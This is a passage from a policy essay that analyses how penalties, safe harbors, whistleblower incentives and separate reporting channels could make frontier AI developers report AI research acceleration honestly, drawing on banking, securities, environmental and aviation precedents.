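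Securities law compensates buyers for losses. If it emerges that AI speeds up a company's research more than the company had admitted, the share price might rise, and people who bought at the lower price would have no loss to claim. They would have a case mainly if the hidden figure led to expensive obligations or a halt to development, and the price fell as a result. Securities liability therefore deters exaggeration more than understatement, and it doesn't cover confidential filings that investors never see.

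The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, for example by concealing known dangers in their products. But Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

### A penalty for forecasts that turn out wrong

All these rules depend on proving something about a statement or the people who made it. Bank supervisors have used a penalty that depends only on results. Many large banks trade bonds, currencies and shares, and use their own models to estimate how much they could lose. Under rules that the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, adopted in 1996, supervisors tested these models as follows:

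1. Each day, the bank forecast a trading loss that it expected to exceed on only 1% of days. This figure is called value at risk.
2. The bank then compared its actual loss with the forecast. A larger loss counted as a miss.
3. The supervisor looked at the number of misses over the previous 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model would produce 2.5 on average.
4. The bank had to hold capital equal to a multiple of its recent average value at risk, calculated over ten days. The multiplier was 3 for a bank with up to four misses. It rose to 3.4 at the fifth miss, then in steps to 4 at the tenth.

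This process is called backtesting. The supervisor didn't need to establish why the bank's forecasts were too low, although it could excuse some misses in the middle range. An accurate model had about an 11% chance of producing five or more misses through bad luck, and almost no chance of producing ten. But if losses exceeded the forecast on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank had a 44% chance of staying at four misses or fewer.

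The highest multiplier was also too low to deter a large understatement. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 4 increases the capital requirement by a third, so a bank that understated its risk by more than 25% would need less capital, even at the highest multiplier, than if it had reported accurately. Deterring such understatements therefore depended on the supervisor's power to make the bank fix or abandon its model.

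*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2018), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, found that under these rules, when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its forecasts substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, and at banks with large trading operations. Models that are slow to adjust to turbulent markets can also cause losses to exceed forecasts more often. But the researchers found further evidence of deliberate under-reporting at a point in the Basel schedule where the benefit of a low forecast changes abruptly.

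The timing of the penalty helps explain this. A low forecast reduces a bank's capital requirement immediately, while misses take months to accumulate. A bank desperate for capital today may accept a higher multiplier next year. An AI developer racing to release a model before a competitor could make the same choice.

Backtesting at least gave supervisors a record of the banks' mistakes within months, much sooner than loan defaults could show that the German banks' estimates were too low.

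### Backtesting acceleration

A regulator could adapt the method for AI. Each quarter, a developer would report its acceleration and how fast it thinks its models would have improved without AI. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of progress on a named capability index. The developer would also report an upper limit that it expects progress to exceed only 5% of the time. If progress exceeded the limit too often, the regulator would multiply the reported acceleration by 1.1 when setting duties. A report of 1.9x would then count as 2.09x and trigger the second duty on the four-step schedule.

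The method has a serious weakness because it can test only the product of the two estimates. Suppose a developer reports an acceleration of 1.9x and progress without AI of 10 index points a year, which gives a forecast of 19 points. If its models gain 24 points, the result suggests an acceleration of 2.4x. But the developer could have hidden this by reporting progress without AI of 12.6 points a year. Its forecast would then have been about 24 points, and the false 1.9x would have passed the test.

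The regulator could prevent this by setting the rate of progress without AI itself, perhaps at each developer's average for some earlier period. Faster progress from any other cause, such as a large purchase of chips, would then count as acceleration by AI. A developer that had accurately reported how much AI helped could reasonably object to being penalized for buying more chips.

Quarterly reporting also produces too little data. A bank gets about 250 results a year, while a developer that reports quarterly gets four. An honest developer that exceeds its limit 5% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one miss in a year, so a single miss is weak evidence of understating. If the regulator waits for a second miss, it will wrongly penalise that honest developer in a given year only 1.4% of the time. But a developer that understates enough to exceed its limit in 30% of quarters will escape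 a penalty that year about 65% of the time. Over two years, the regulator would catch the understating developer about 75% of the time, but by then the figures might be far out of date.

Asking for more forecasts would help a little. A developer could also predict its agents' success rates, the computing power they will use and the share of tasks they will lead. However, one unexpectedly good model could exceed all of these forecasts at once, so twenty of them would provide much less information than twenty independent ones. The developer also decides when to finish a model and when to score it, which lets it influence the results in a way that a bank can't.

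These problems make an automatic penalty hard to justify. If a developer's forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction, a regulator would still have good reason to inspect its internal estimates. A developer whose progress exceeds its forecast six quarters in a row should have to explain why it didn't revise its forecasting method after the third.

### Executives who sign the report

A company's fine falls mainly on its shareholders, and the executive who approved the false report may have left by the time the company pays. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore made executives personally responsible for financial reports. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over its disclosures.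 An executive who wilfully certifies a report she knows to be false faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

Personal penalties can deter under-reporting when a company fine doesn't. In the worked example, a developer at 2.2x gains an expected $300 million by under-reporting, but an executive who owns 1% of the company gains only $3 million of that. With a 20% chance of discovery, a personal loss worth more than $15 million would deter her, and many executives would value their careers and freedom at more than that. A founder who owns 10% would gain $30 million, so the personal loss would have to exceed $150 million.

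The evidence on certification is mixed. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered executives at 947 of the largest American companies to certify their recent reports. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the stock market hardly reacted. Beverly Hirtle's 2006 study of bank holding companies found that their share prices rose when executives certified, perhaps because investors find banks' accounts unusually hard to judge. Both studies measured investors' reactions, which are only indirect evidence of whether the reports became more accurate.

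Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) that companies increasingly adjusted their profits through accounting estimates until 2002, and did so much less afterwards. But they made more use of real decisions that improve the figures, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many things at once and followed several scandals, so these shifts can't be attributed to certification alone. An AI developer whose executives had to certify its acceleration figure might also start timing its use of new models to influence the figure, rather than adjusting the estimate.

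Certification can also make an executive hesitate to approve a false report. Weston Smith, the finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, at first refused to certify its false accounts in August 2002. He then signed, but went to the authorities the following March and pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged HealthSouth's founder, Richard Scrushy, with false certification, but a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though several of the company's former finance chiefs had admitted to the fraud. His acquittal shows how hard it is to prove what a chief executive knew.

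None of the three state laws requires an executive to certify a developer's statements about risk. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign and certify the audit results. According to LegiPlex, an early version of SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have expanded the crime of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury provisions before passing the bill.

When a company reports its acceleration, the chief executive and the head of research could certify that the figure is no lower than the company's best evidence supports, and that they have disclosed every higher internal estimate with the reasons for rejecting it. Because these claims are about the company's records, a prosecutor could prove them false much more easily than prove what the true acceleration was. The head of research should sign because a chief executive could otherwise claim not to have understood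 the estimate.

### Vague reports and deliberate ignorance

The main objection to harsh penalties is that they punish precise statements. A lawyer who fears a $10 billion penalty will advise a developer to write "AI meaningfully assists our research" instead of "2.2x", and may advise against calculating the number at all. American patent law has had this problem. Courts can triple the damages for deliberate infringement, so some lawyers have told engineers not to read other companies' patents.

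Current AI laws make it easy for developers to remain ignorant, since the confidential summaries under California's SB 53 cover only assessments that a developer has chosen to make. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, but largely lets the developer choose the methods. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if a reporting duty depends on them and the law sets no minimum requirements.

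In the worked example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its acceleration is above 2.0x. If measurement is optional and the developer would report the result accurately, measuring costs it an expected $250 million in new obligations. Raising the penalty for false reports does not weaken this incentive to avoid measuring, because a developer that never measures has no figure to falsify.

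The best response is to require developers to measure, which could combine a prescribed calculation with a signed quarterly estimate. The regulator can easily check whether a developer has done this, so a penalty slightly above $250 million would remove the advantage of not knowing in the example. The regulator could also discourage vague answers by treating them as the highest value they allow. Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its work "but not yet by a factor of 2" would then count as 2.0x unless the company supplied a number.

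The duty also needs rules on record-keeping, or a developer could measure carefully and delete the results. The three state laws require developers to keep for five years anything they redact from published documents, but don't require the same for the internal estimates behind those documents. A law on acceleration could require developers to keep every version of the estimate, the data and code needed to reproduce it, the agents' logs and a list of the people who received it. If any of these records disappeared, a court could presume they would have supported a higher figure. Sarbanes-Oxley goes further, punishing anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation with up to 20 years in prison.

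A developer could still do the prescribed calculation and avoid asking harder questions. The patent example suggests that some companies would try hard to stay ignorant. But a frontier developer needs to know how much AI speeds up its research to decide how many people to hire and how much computing power to buy. As long as those decisions depend on internal estimates, a company that refuses to make any will decide badly.

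A developer that keeps records for years may also find its own mistakes in them later. If it discovers that last year's reported 1.9x should have been 2.3x, a severe penalty for false reports gives it a strong reason to say nothing.

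## Reduced penalties for developers that disclose and correct

A safe harbor removes or reduces a penalty for those who disclose under stated conditions. It can make admitting a mistake a better option than waiting to see whether anyone notices. But terms that are too generous also weaken the deterrent against filing a false report in the first place.

### Charging slightly less than the expected penalty

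Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out terms that encourage confession without weakening deterrence. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a penalty s on offenders. Anyone who confesses pays r instead and avoids the examination. An offender who cares only about money confesses when

r ≤ p × s.

In the worked example, an understatement of 0.2 has a 20% chance of detection, and the penalty is $1 billion, so the expected penalty is $200 million. If the regulator charges $190 million to a developer that confesses, confessing saves the developer $10 million on average. Under-reporting is still almost as unattractive as before, because the developer still expects to pay at least $190 million. The regulator also saves the expense of investigating developers that confess.

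The charge for confessing has to be lower when detection is less likely. An understatement of 0.1 has a 5% chance of detection, so no developer would pay more than $50 million to confess it. When Kaplow and Shavell allow for several degrees of harm, the best policy is to focus examinations on people who report no harm and never examine those who admit the worst harm. A regulator of AI developers would likewise spend most of its effort on those that report low figures.

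The basic model assumes that examinations are accurate and that offenders know what they did, judge the chance of detection correctly and care only about the average cost. The case for self-reporting doesn't depend on all of these assumptions. People who dislike risk have an extra reason to confess, since they exchange a gamble for a fixed payment, and the advantage of self-reporting grows when examinations are sometimes wrong. However, processing confessions can cost more than it saves, which is one reason drivers don't report their own illegal left turns. Kaplow and Shavell also think that real discounts are often too small, and that some offenders stay silent because they know they are unlikely to be caught.

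For AI research acceleration, the most doubtful assumption is that a developer that admits under-reporting faces only the penalty. Correcting the figure can also place new obligations on the developer, which a regulator would still want to enforce even if it waived the penalty.

### What the EPA waives and what it still collects

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered this kind of leniency since 1995 under its Audit Policy. Industry had wanted protection after several companies received significant fines for illegal pollution that they had discovered and reported to regulators themselves.

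The EPA's fines generally have two parts. The gravity component depends on how serious the violation was, while the economic benefit component takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, explain that the agency waives the whole gravity component if a company:

1. finds the violation through a systematic auditing programme;
2. discloses it within 21 days, without prompting from the government or a private plaintiff;
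3. corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent a recurrence;
4. cooperates with the agency throughout.

A company that meets every condition except systematic auditing gets a 75% penalty reduction. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. The agency can still collect the economic benefit a company gained from the violation, according to EPA's *Compliance Incentives*. It also doesn't recommend criminal prosecution for companies that qualify, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*.

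The policy is only a guideline for officials, so a company can't enforce it. By 2001, 26 states had passed laws that kept companies' audit documents out of court, gave immunity to companies that disclosed, or did both. The EPA thought such laws went too far and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that adopted them.

### Mostly paperwork

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with violations that the EPA found through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of those the EPA found. The average proposed fine, before any discount for disclosure, was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

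The structure of the discount may explain this. Suppose two violations each carry a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, so staying silent costs $200,000 on average. The first is a paperwork failure that saved the company almost nothing. The EPA waives the 98% of the fine that is for gravity, so disclosing the failure costs only $20,000. The second is illegal pollution that saved the company $500,000 in equipment. Disclosing it costs $500,000 even after the EPA waives the rest of the fine, so the company discloses only the paperwork failure.

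For example, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites, mostly failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The EPA waived $2.38 million in gravity penalties for the battery violations, and GTE's economic benefit from them was just $52,264.

Pfaff and Sanchirico couldn't test this explanation properly, because they rarely knew how much of a fine came from each of its two parts. Paperwork failures may also be easier to find, and disclosing illegal emissions can invite private lawsuits. Some companies may even have disclosed minor violations to distract the agency from major ones. An AI developer could do the same by reporting several mislabelled computing jobs while leaving its strongest internal model out of the calculation. A regulator therefore shouldn't judge a safe harbor, or a developer's candour, by the number of disclosures.

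Researchers disagree about whether enforcement makes companies more willing to disclose. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 whose violations were discovered in other ways, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. But inspectors had presumably caught many of the companies in the second group, which would make any effect of inspections hard to see. Short and Toffel's result also fits Kaplow and Shavell's model better, since a company that doesn't fear detection has nothing to gain from a reduced penalty.

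Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement effort away from them. In another version of the study, they found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but none among those with more problematic histories. Companies that disclose voluntarily may already intend to improve, so the policy may not have caused all of the change.

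Candid AI developers may not get the same relief from scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting of AI incidents is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Examining every developer on the same fixed schedule would offset this disadvantage.

### Southwest's overdue inspections

The FAA runs a disclosure programme for airlines, separate from the Aviation Safety Reporting System for individuals. An airline can receive a letter of correction instead of a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation promptly and before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately, and puts a lasting fix in place.

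In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of dozens of Boeing 737s. To stop the violation, the airline should have grounded the aircraft until it had inspected them. But the FAA supervisor overseeing the airline's maintenance accepted the disclosure while the aircraft were still flying.

The case became public in March 2008, when the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. The agency alleged that 46 aircraft had made 59,791 flights while overdue for inspection, and another 1,451 in the nine days after Southwest discovered the problem. Southwest later found cracks in six of the aircraft. Two FAA inspectors told a congressional committee that managers had ignored or obstructed their attempts to enforce the rules. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

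Under the programme, the airline could avoid a penalty without any check that it had met the main condition. The FAA responded by requiring more senior review of disclosures, and a 2012 law required its inspectors to verify that airlines complete the corrections they promise. The case shows the danger of letting an official who works closely with a company decide alone whether the company has earned leniency, though one case can't show how often such failures happened.

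An AI developer that corrects a false figure also has to take on the duties that come with the right one, and a regulator would need to check that it has done both. If the developer files the correct figure of 2.2x but delays the required security for another six months, the risk remains.

### Correcting a report that was 0.2 too low

Suppose a developer reported 1.99x and then discovers the figure should have been 2.19x. If it says nothing, its expected penalty is again $200 million. The regulator offers to replace the penalty with a smaller charge if the developer corrects the report. Whether the developer accepts depends on what else the correction would trigger.

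| Schedule of obligations | Obligation that the correction triggers | Expected penalty for silence | Charge below which correcting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 2.0x | $500M | $200M | None |
| Even slope from 1.5x to 3.0x | $67M | $200M | $133M |
| Four steps | $75M | $200M | $125M |

Even complete forgiveness fails at the single threshold, because the developer would pay $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. The obligation has the same effect as the economic benefit that the EPA still collects from polluters. Forgiveness would work only if the chance of detection rose above 50%, or if the regulator paid the developer more than $300 million to correct its report. On the slope, the correction costs 0.2 × $333 million, or about $67 million, so the regulator could also charge the developer up to about $133 million without removing the incentive to correct.

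A developer that won't knowingly lie may correct its report even at the single threshold. Its next quarterly report will have to be accurate anyway, so silence only postpones the obligation. If the $500 million is spread evenly over a year, waiting a quarter reduces it to $375 million but leaves the expected penalty of $200 million for the old report, so waiting costs $575 million in total. Correcting now is cheaper if the charge for doing so is below $75 million. A safe harbor at a single threshold can therefore persuade an honest developer to correct its report early, but not one that is willing to keep under-reporting.

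Even if the regulator waived the whole penalty, a developer would not disclose a small error on the slope. An error of 0.05 has an expected penalty of $12.5 million, while correcting it costs about $16.7 million. On these assumptions, correction saves the developer money only for errors larger than about 0.067. Requiring a special filing for every small error therefore makes little sense. A developer could instead list such errors in its next regular report, and the regulator could investigate if they were repeatedly in the same direction.

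The calculation also assumes the regulator can waive the whole $1 billion. If $600 million of it is lost business and reputation, and customers and investors punish an admitted error a fifth as much as an exposed one, a voluntary correction would still cost the developer $120 million. On the slope, the developer would then correct its report only if the charge were below about $13 million. A regulator could limit this loss by keeping the correction confidential if the original figure was confidential. But if the developer misled investors or the public, it should have to correct the public record too.

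### Terms for a safe harbor

The following terms would adapt the EPA and FAA programmes to reports of AI research acceleration:

1. The developer notifies the regulator within seven days of the first credible internal estimate that shows a significant error, and before the regulator or an outside assessor has raised it.
2. It hands over its full records of the estimate.
3. It files a corrected figure within 30 days, takes on the duties that the figure brings, and fixes the cause of the error.
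4. An assessor that the developer didn't choose confirms the correction before the regulator waives anything.
5. The developer still pays back what it saved while the low figure stood, but owes no further fine for an honest mistake.
6. The safe harbor doesn't cover errors that contributed to serious harm, or figures that the developer knew were false when it filed them.

The EPA's 21-day deadline would be too long for a figure that can change quickly. At 0.25x a month, acceleration would rise by about 0.17x in that time. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would give frontier developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A short deadline also works well with rewards for employees, because managers have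 a good reason to report an error sooner if an engineer can earn millions by reporting it first.

Goldberg Segalla notes that the EPA doesn't reduce penalties for a violation that the company found through monitoring the law requires. A legislature would do harm if it copied this condition for AI. If developers had to estimate their acceleration every quarter, they would probably find most of their errors during that work, and none of those errors would qualify for reduced penalties.

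Developers also need a reason to look for errors beyond what the law requires. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that companies avoid investigating themselves because regulators may use the results against them, and propose making fines depend on how hard a company investigated. Suppose a thorough internal review leaves records that raise the chance of detection from 20% to 40%. The expected penalty for an undisclosed error would double from $200 million to $400 million. If the regulator halved the penalty for developers that had carried out such a review, the expected penalty would return to $200 million, so the review would no longer increase the developer's legal risk.

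Excluding deliberate lies is harder to justify than it looks. Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies to deliberate offenders too, and a company whose managers lied last year has no reason to come forward if it will get no discount. But a full waiver would let managers lie and plan to confess only if they were about to be caught. Suppose a developer on the slope deliberately under-reports by 0.2, and gets enough warning of 80% of successful investigations to confess first. It has an 80% chance of escaping detection, a 16% chance of confessing and paying the $67 million it had avoided, and a 4% chance of paying the $1 billion penalty. Its expected gain is 0.84 × $67 million − $40 million, or about $16 million. Without the safe harbor, it would expect to lose $133 million.

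A charge of $130 million for confessing would turn that gain into an expected loss of about $5 million. A legislature could therefore offer deliberate offenders a modest discount instead of a waiver, perhaps only if the company identifies the managers responsible. The right discount depends on the chance of detection, which the regulator can only guess. Lies also tend to leave messages and witnesses, so the discount should be smaller than for an honest error of the same size. Excluding lies from the discount altogether is simpler, and leaves employees and assessors to discover them.

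A penalty discount is worth less if it binds only one authority. A developer that corrected a report in California could still face action in New York, Illinois or Brussels, or a lawsuit from investors, based on the same admission. The dispute between the EPA and the states shows how easily such promises can conflict. A federal law could protect developers nationwide. Without one, state regulators could at least agree in advance to recognise one another's safe harbors.

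### Estimates that turn out wrong

A developer that files its best estimate hasn't under-reported, even if later evidence contradicts the figure. It should have to correct the figure but shouldn't owe a fine or need leniency.

US securities law has a safe harbor for a similar problem. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts, that turn out wrong. A company can qualify by identifying the statement as a forecast and adding meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, an investor has to prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false.

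The act wouldn't cover most reports of acceleration, because they describe the present or the recent past. It also excludes statements made in an initial public offering, so it wouldn't protect forecasts in Anthropic's S-1. Nor does it stop the SEC from bringing its own cases. But estimates of acceleration are often as uncertain as forecasts, so a similar protection could suit them.

Copying the act's terms would protect too much. Good warnings alone can be enough under the act, so some courts have protected forecasts even when investors claimed that executives knew they were false. A rule for AI should require honest belief as well as specific warnings. "Actual acceleration may differ" is useless to a regulator, but a range, a list of the models included and the highest internal estimate the company rejected would help it judge the figure. Courts have rejected warnings that something might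 happen when it already had. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't be protected by a warning that its acceleration might exceed 2.0x if its own best estimate already does.

California's SB 53 already excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a law on acceleration could make this protection more predictable. If a developer filed the full range of its estimate and its reasoning with the original report, the regulator could presume that the estimate was reasonable. The developer would lose that presumption if its records contained a higher estimate that it hadn't disclosed, or if it missed the deadline for correcting the estimate.

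## Combining the designs for AI research acceleration

The rules that produced honest reports in other industries worked partly because of what people were reporting. NASA receives about a hundred thousand aviation safety reports a year, and a large bank grades thousands of borrowers. With that many similar cases, a regulator can find a bias in the average and tolerate an error in any one of them. Gujarat's auditors measured particles in the air, which a second team could measure again. In banking, many bad estimates eventually came to light when borrowers defaulted or trading losses exceeded the forecasts. American pilots also trusted NASA with their reports because it couldn't fine them.

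AI research acceleration meets few of these conditions. A handful of secretive developers would each report one main figure, which might be out of date within a quarter. That figure compares actual progress with hypothetical progress, so no later event can show whether it was correct. A regulator would also start with no past reports for comparison. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, published by the think tank RAND) found no systematic reporting of how much research AI carries out, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI's own ideas contribute to better models.

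One advantage of having so few developers is that a regulator could examine each of them every quarter, which no pollution agency could do with the factories it regulates.

| Design | Condition it needs | Does AI meet it? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated obligations | Some risk of detection even for small understatements, and duties that divide into parts | Partly: computing power divides easily, but security doesn't | Nearly every developer understates by as much as nobody can prove |
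| Decoupled reporting | A recipient without power over the reporter, and so many reports that one rarely changes policy | No | The legislature reads the figures and passes a new threshold |
| Independent measurement | A quantity that a second assessor can measure again | For computing use and index scores, but not for acceleration itself | Competent assessors disagree, and the developer cites the lowest |
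| Whistleblower protection | Several people who see both the internal and the reported figure | For now | AI agents prepare the estimate, and hardly anyone sees both |
| Penalties for misreporting | Proof of what the company knew | Only if the company makes and keeps internal estimates | Developers write vaguely or stop estimating |
| Leniency | A real fear of detection, and a correction that costs less than silence | Not at a single threshold | Developers confess to paperwork errors and hide expensive ones |

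The whistleblower row may be the most encouraging. IFP notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools to slow automated AI research. Signing a group letter is much safer than reporting one's own employer, but the letter suggests that many insiders worry about the pace of this research and are willing to say so publicly.

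### One channel for learning, another for enforcement

A government that uses a developer's report to set the developer's duties can't also promise that the report will have no consequences. It could instead run two reporting channels. In one, the developer would send its best estimate of AI research acceleration, with its reasoning, to a research body that has no power over the developer. In the other, the developer would file the number that determines its duties, which an assessor would check.

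Combining regulatory filings with a protected channel to researchers fails if developers report the same measure through both. A developer that reports a 1.99x acceleration to the regulator can't safely tell the researchers 2.2x, because a leak or a careless official could expose the contradiction. It would report 1.99x to both, and the government would learn nothing from the protected channel.

The enforcement channel should therefore carry different quantities from the protected channel, preferably ones an assessor can recalculate from records, such as the developer's computing use or the growth of its index scores since a fixed date. The protected channel would carry the developer's view of how much of that growth AI caused. A developer could then report 2.2x to the researchers without contradicting its other filings.

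If duties depend on index growth, a developer could face heavier duties because it bought more chips, even if AI had contributed little. A legislature might consider that unfair if it is worried about humans losing control of research, but it might not mind if its concern is how little time society has to prepare for new capabilities, since the cause of faster progress makes little difference to that problem.

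Protection works better when duties are gradual, because a developer that doubts the protection has less to gain from under-reporting. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that its protected figure will later affect its obligations, and the penalty and detection rule of the worked example still apply to lies. With a single threshold, under-reporting would be profitable for true values from 2.00x to 2.07x. On the slope from 1.5x to 3.0x, each unit of understatement would save only 5% of $333 million, or about $17 million, and the most profitable understatement would be about 0.002.

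The protection should cover the report itself and leave the company's other records open to inspection. Otherwise a developer could shield damaging memos from investigators by attaching them to a protected report. Aviation has a similar limit, since the FAA can still act on evidence of a violation that it obtains independently of the report.

### How a possible tip changes the other designs

On the slope, a developer can gain at most about $5.6 million by under-reporting. A 0.6% chance of a tip that leads to a $1 billion loss is enough to offset that gain, compared with the 50% chance needed at the single threshold.

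Few employees would risk their careers to report the understatement of 0.03 that earns the $5.6 million. But they might report the understatement of 0.33, worth about $106 million, that is profitable on the slope when outsiders can't prove anything smaller than 0.3. A tip backed by internal documents doesn't depend on outside measurement. This larger understatement would be unprofitable if the chance of a tip were above about 11%. If three employees each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one tip would be about 14%.

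Tips also make leniency worth accepting. At the single threshold, the developer that had reported 1.99x instead of 2.19x would not correct its figure even with full forgiveness, because with a 20% chance of being caught, silence cost less than the $500 million obligation. If ten employees know about the error and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the detection probability rises to about 52% and the expected cost of silence rises to about $520 million. The developer would then correct its report if the regulator charged less than about $20 million. On the slope, where the correction adds only $67 million in new duties, the regulator could charge up to about $450 million.

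Leniency can weaken employees' incentive to report internally, however. If an engineer tells her manager about an understatement and the company corrects it under a safe harbor, there may be no penalty and so no award for her. She would do better to go straight to the regulator. To avoid this, the regulator could pay a smaller award when an internal report leads to a correction, for example 10% of the new duties from the correction. For an error of 0.2 in the slope, that would be $6.7 million, more than the $3 million the engineer in the earlier example stood to lose.

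### Better detection and the problem of honest error

In every formula so far, the detection constant k and the penalty F appear only as a product, so making detection ten times as sensitive deters under-reporting as much as making the penalty ten times as large. But a larger penalty costs honest developers more when the regulator penalises them by mistake, so a regulator that can get better evidence should do so rather than raise the penalty.

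Outside estimates are too imprecise to make detection ten times as sensitive, but comparing a report with the developer's own records might do it. Combined with the slope, the most profitable understatement would then be

e = 333/(2 × 50 × 1,000) ≈ 0.003.

| Obligation | Detection probability | Understatement that pays | Largest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 5e² | Up to 0.32 | Almost $500M |
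| Single threshold | 50e² | Up to 0.10 | Almost $500M |
| Slope | 5e² | About 0.03 | $5.6M |
| Slope | 50e² | About 0.003 | $0.6M |

A false report on the slope would now earn the developer about $600,000, which is probably less than it would cost to prepare. Honest error would distort reports far more than deliberate understatement, because the interval around METR's estimate for Anthropic corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33, a hundred times the remaining understatement.

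Strict penalties could make this worse. Suppose a developer always files its honest estimate, which is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the assessor knows the true figure and the regulator penalises any shortfall of e with probability 50e². The developer would pay the $1 billion penalty about 32% of the time, an expected loss of roughly $320 million. It would do best to add about 0.29 to every estimate and pay around $96 million in extra duties. The regulator would have replaced an understatement of 0.003 with an overstatement of 0.29, and the reports would still not show what developers believed.

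The solution is to fine a developer only for filing a lower figure than its own best evidence supported. After an honest error on the slope, the developer could make up the shortfall once it had a better figure, or receive a credit if the error went the other way. Credits work well for payments but poorly for other duties, because a regulator can't give back the time lost to a delayed release.

A regulator could also reduce the error by basing duties on something easier to measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the hours used by every computing job, along with details including its purpose, user, chip type and AI model. The companies would weight the hours by chip type, separate work on new capabilities from everything else, and publish the shares. In one of their examples, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing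 power normally and 20% under a deliberate slowdown.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. No regulator has tried it, so that figure is untested. METR's interval runs from 21% below its central estimate to 47% above it, even though the developer had invited METR in. Computing shares suit the enforcement channel because the total has to match physical machines, though they don't measure acceleration.

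### California's recommendations

Several governments and organisations have proposed packages that combine some of these designs. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| Package | What developers would report | What a high figure would trigger | Who would check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Quarterly division of computing power, including the share for AI-run research | A possible state cap on that share | Evaluators licensed by the state | Recommendations to the legislature |
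| FRONTIER Act | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Duties depend mainly on the developer's size | Independent auditors | Introduced in July; revision outlined in November |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal models that can speed up or automate AI research unprompted | A report within seven days | Commerce Department | Introduced in June |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Safety plans, reports on new models and major incidents | No automatic duty; a court could halt a model that poses an imminent danger | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Private draft |
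| IFP's recommendations | Detailed measures of automated research, voluntarily | Possible shift of resources, under federal guidelines | Outside researchers, from published data | Policy proposal |

California's package began in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking for recommendations on several measures from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including outside safety evaluation and a way to shut down dangerous models (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency responded on 18 November after consulting four outside experts. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to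 cap recursive self-improvement.

The reporting rule is the part of the package closest to a duty based on acceleration. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary supporting the package, that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

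This uses one reporting channel for both learning and enforcement. A developer wouldn't know what share would prompt the state to act, so it would have a reason to under-report its share at every level. The simplest way would be to relabel research as something else, and Wiblin urges legislators to define AI research so that companies can't do this. A cap on the share also allows the amount to grow, since a company that doubled its total computing power could double the computing power behind its AI-run research and still report the same percentage.

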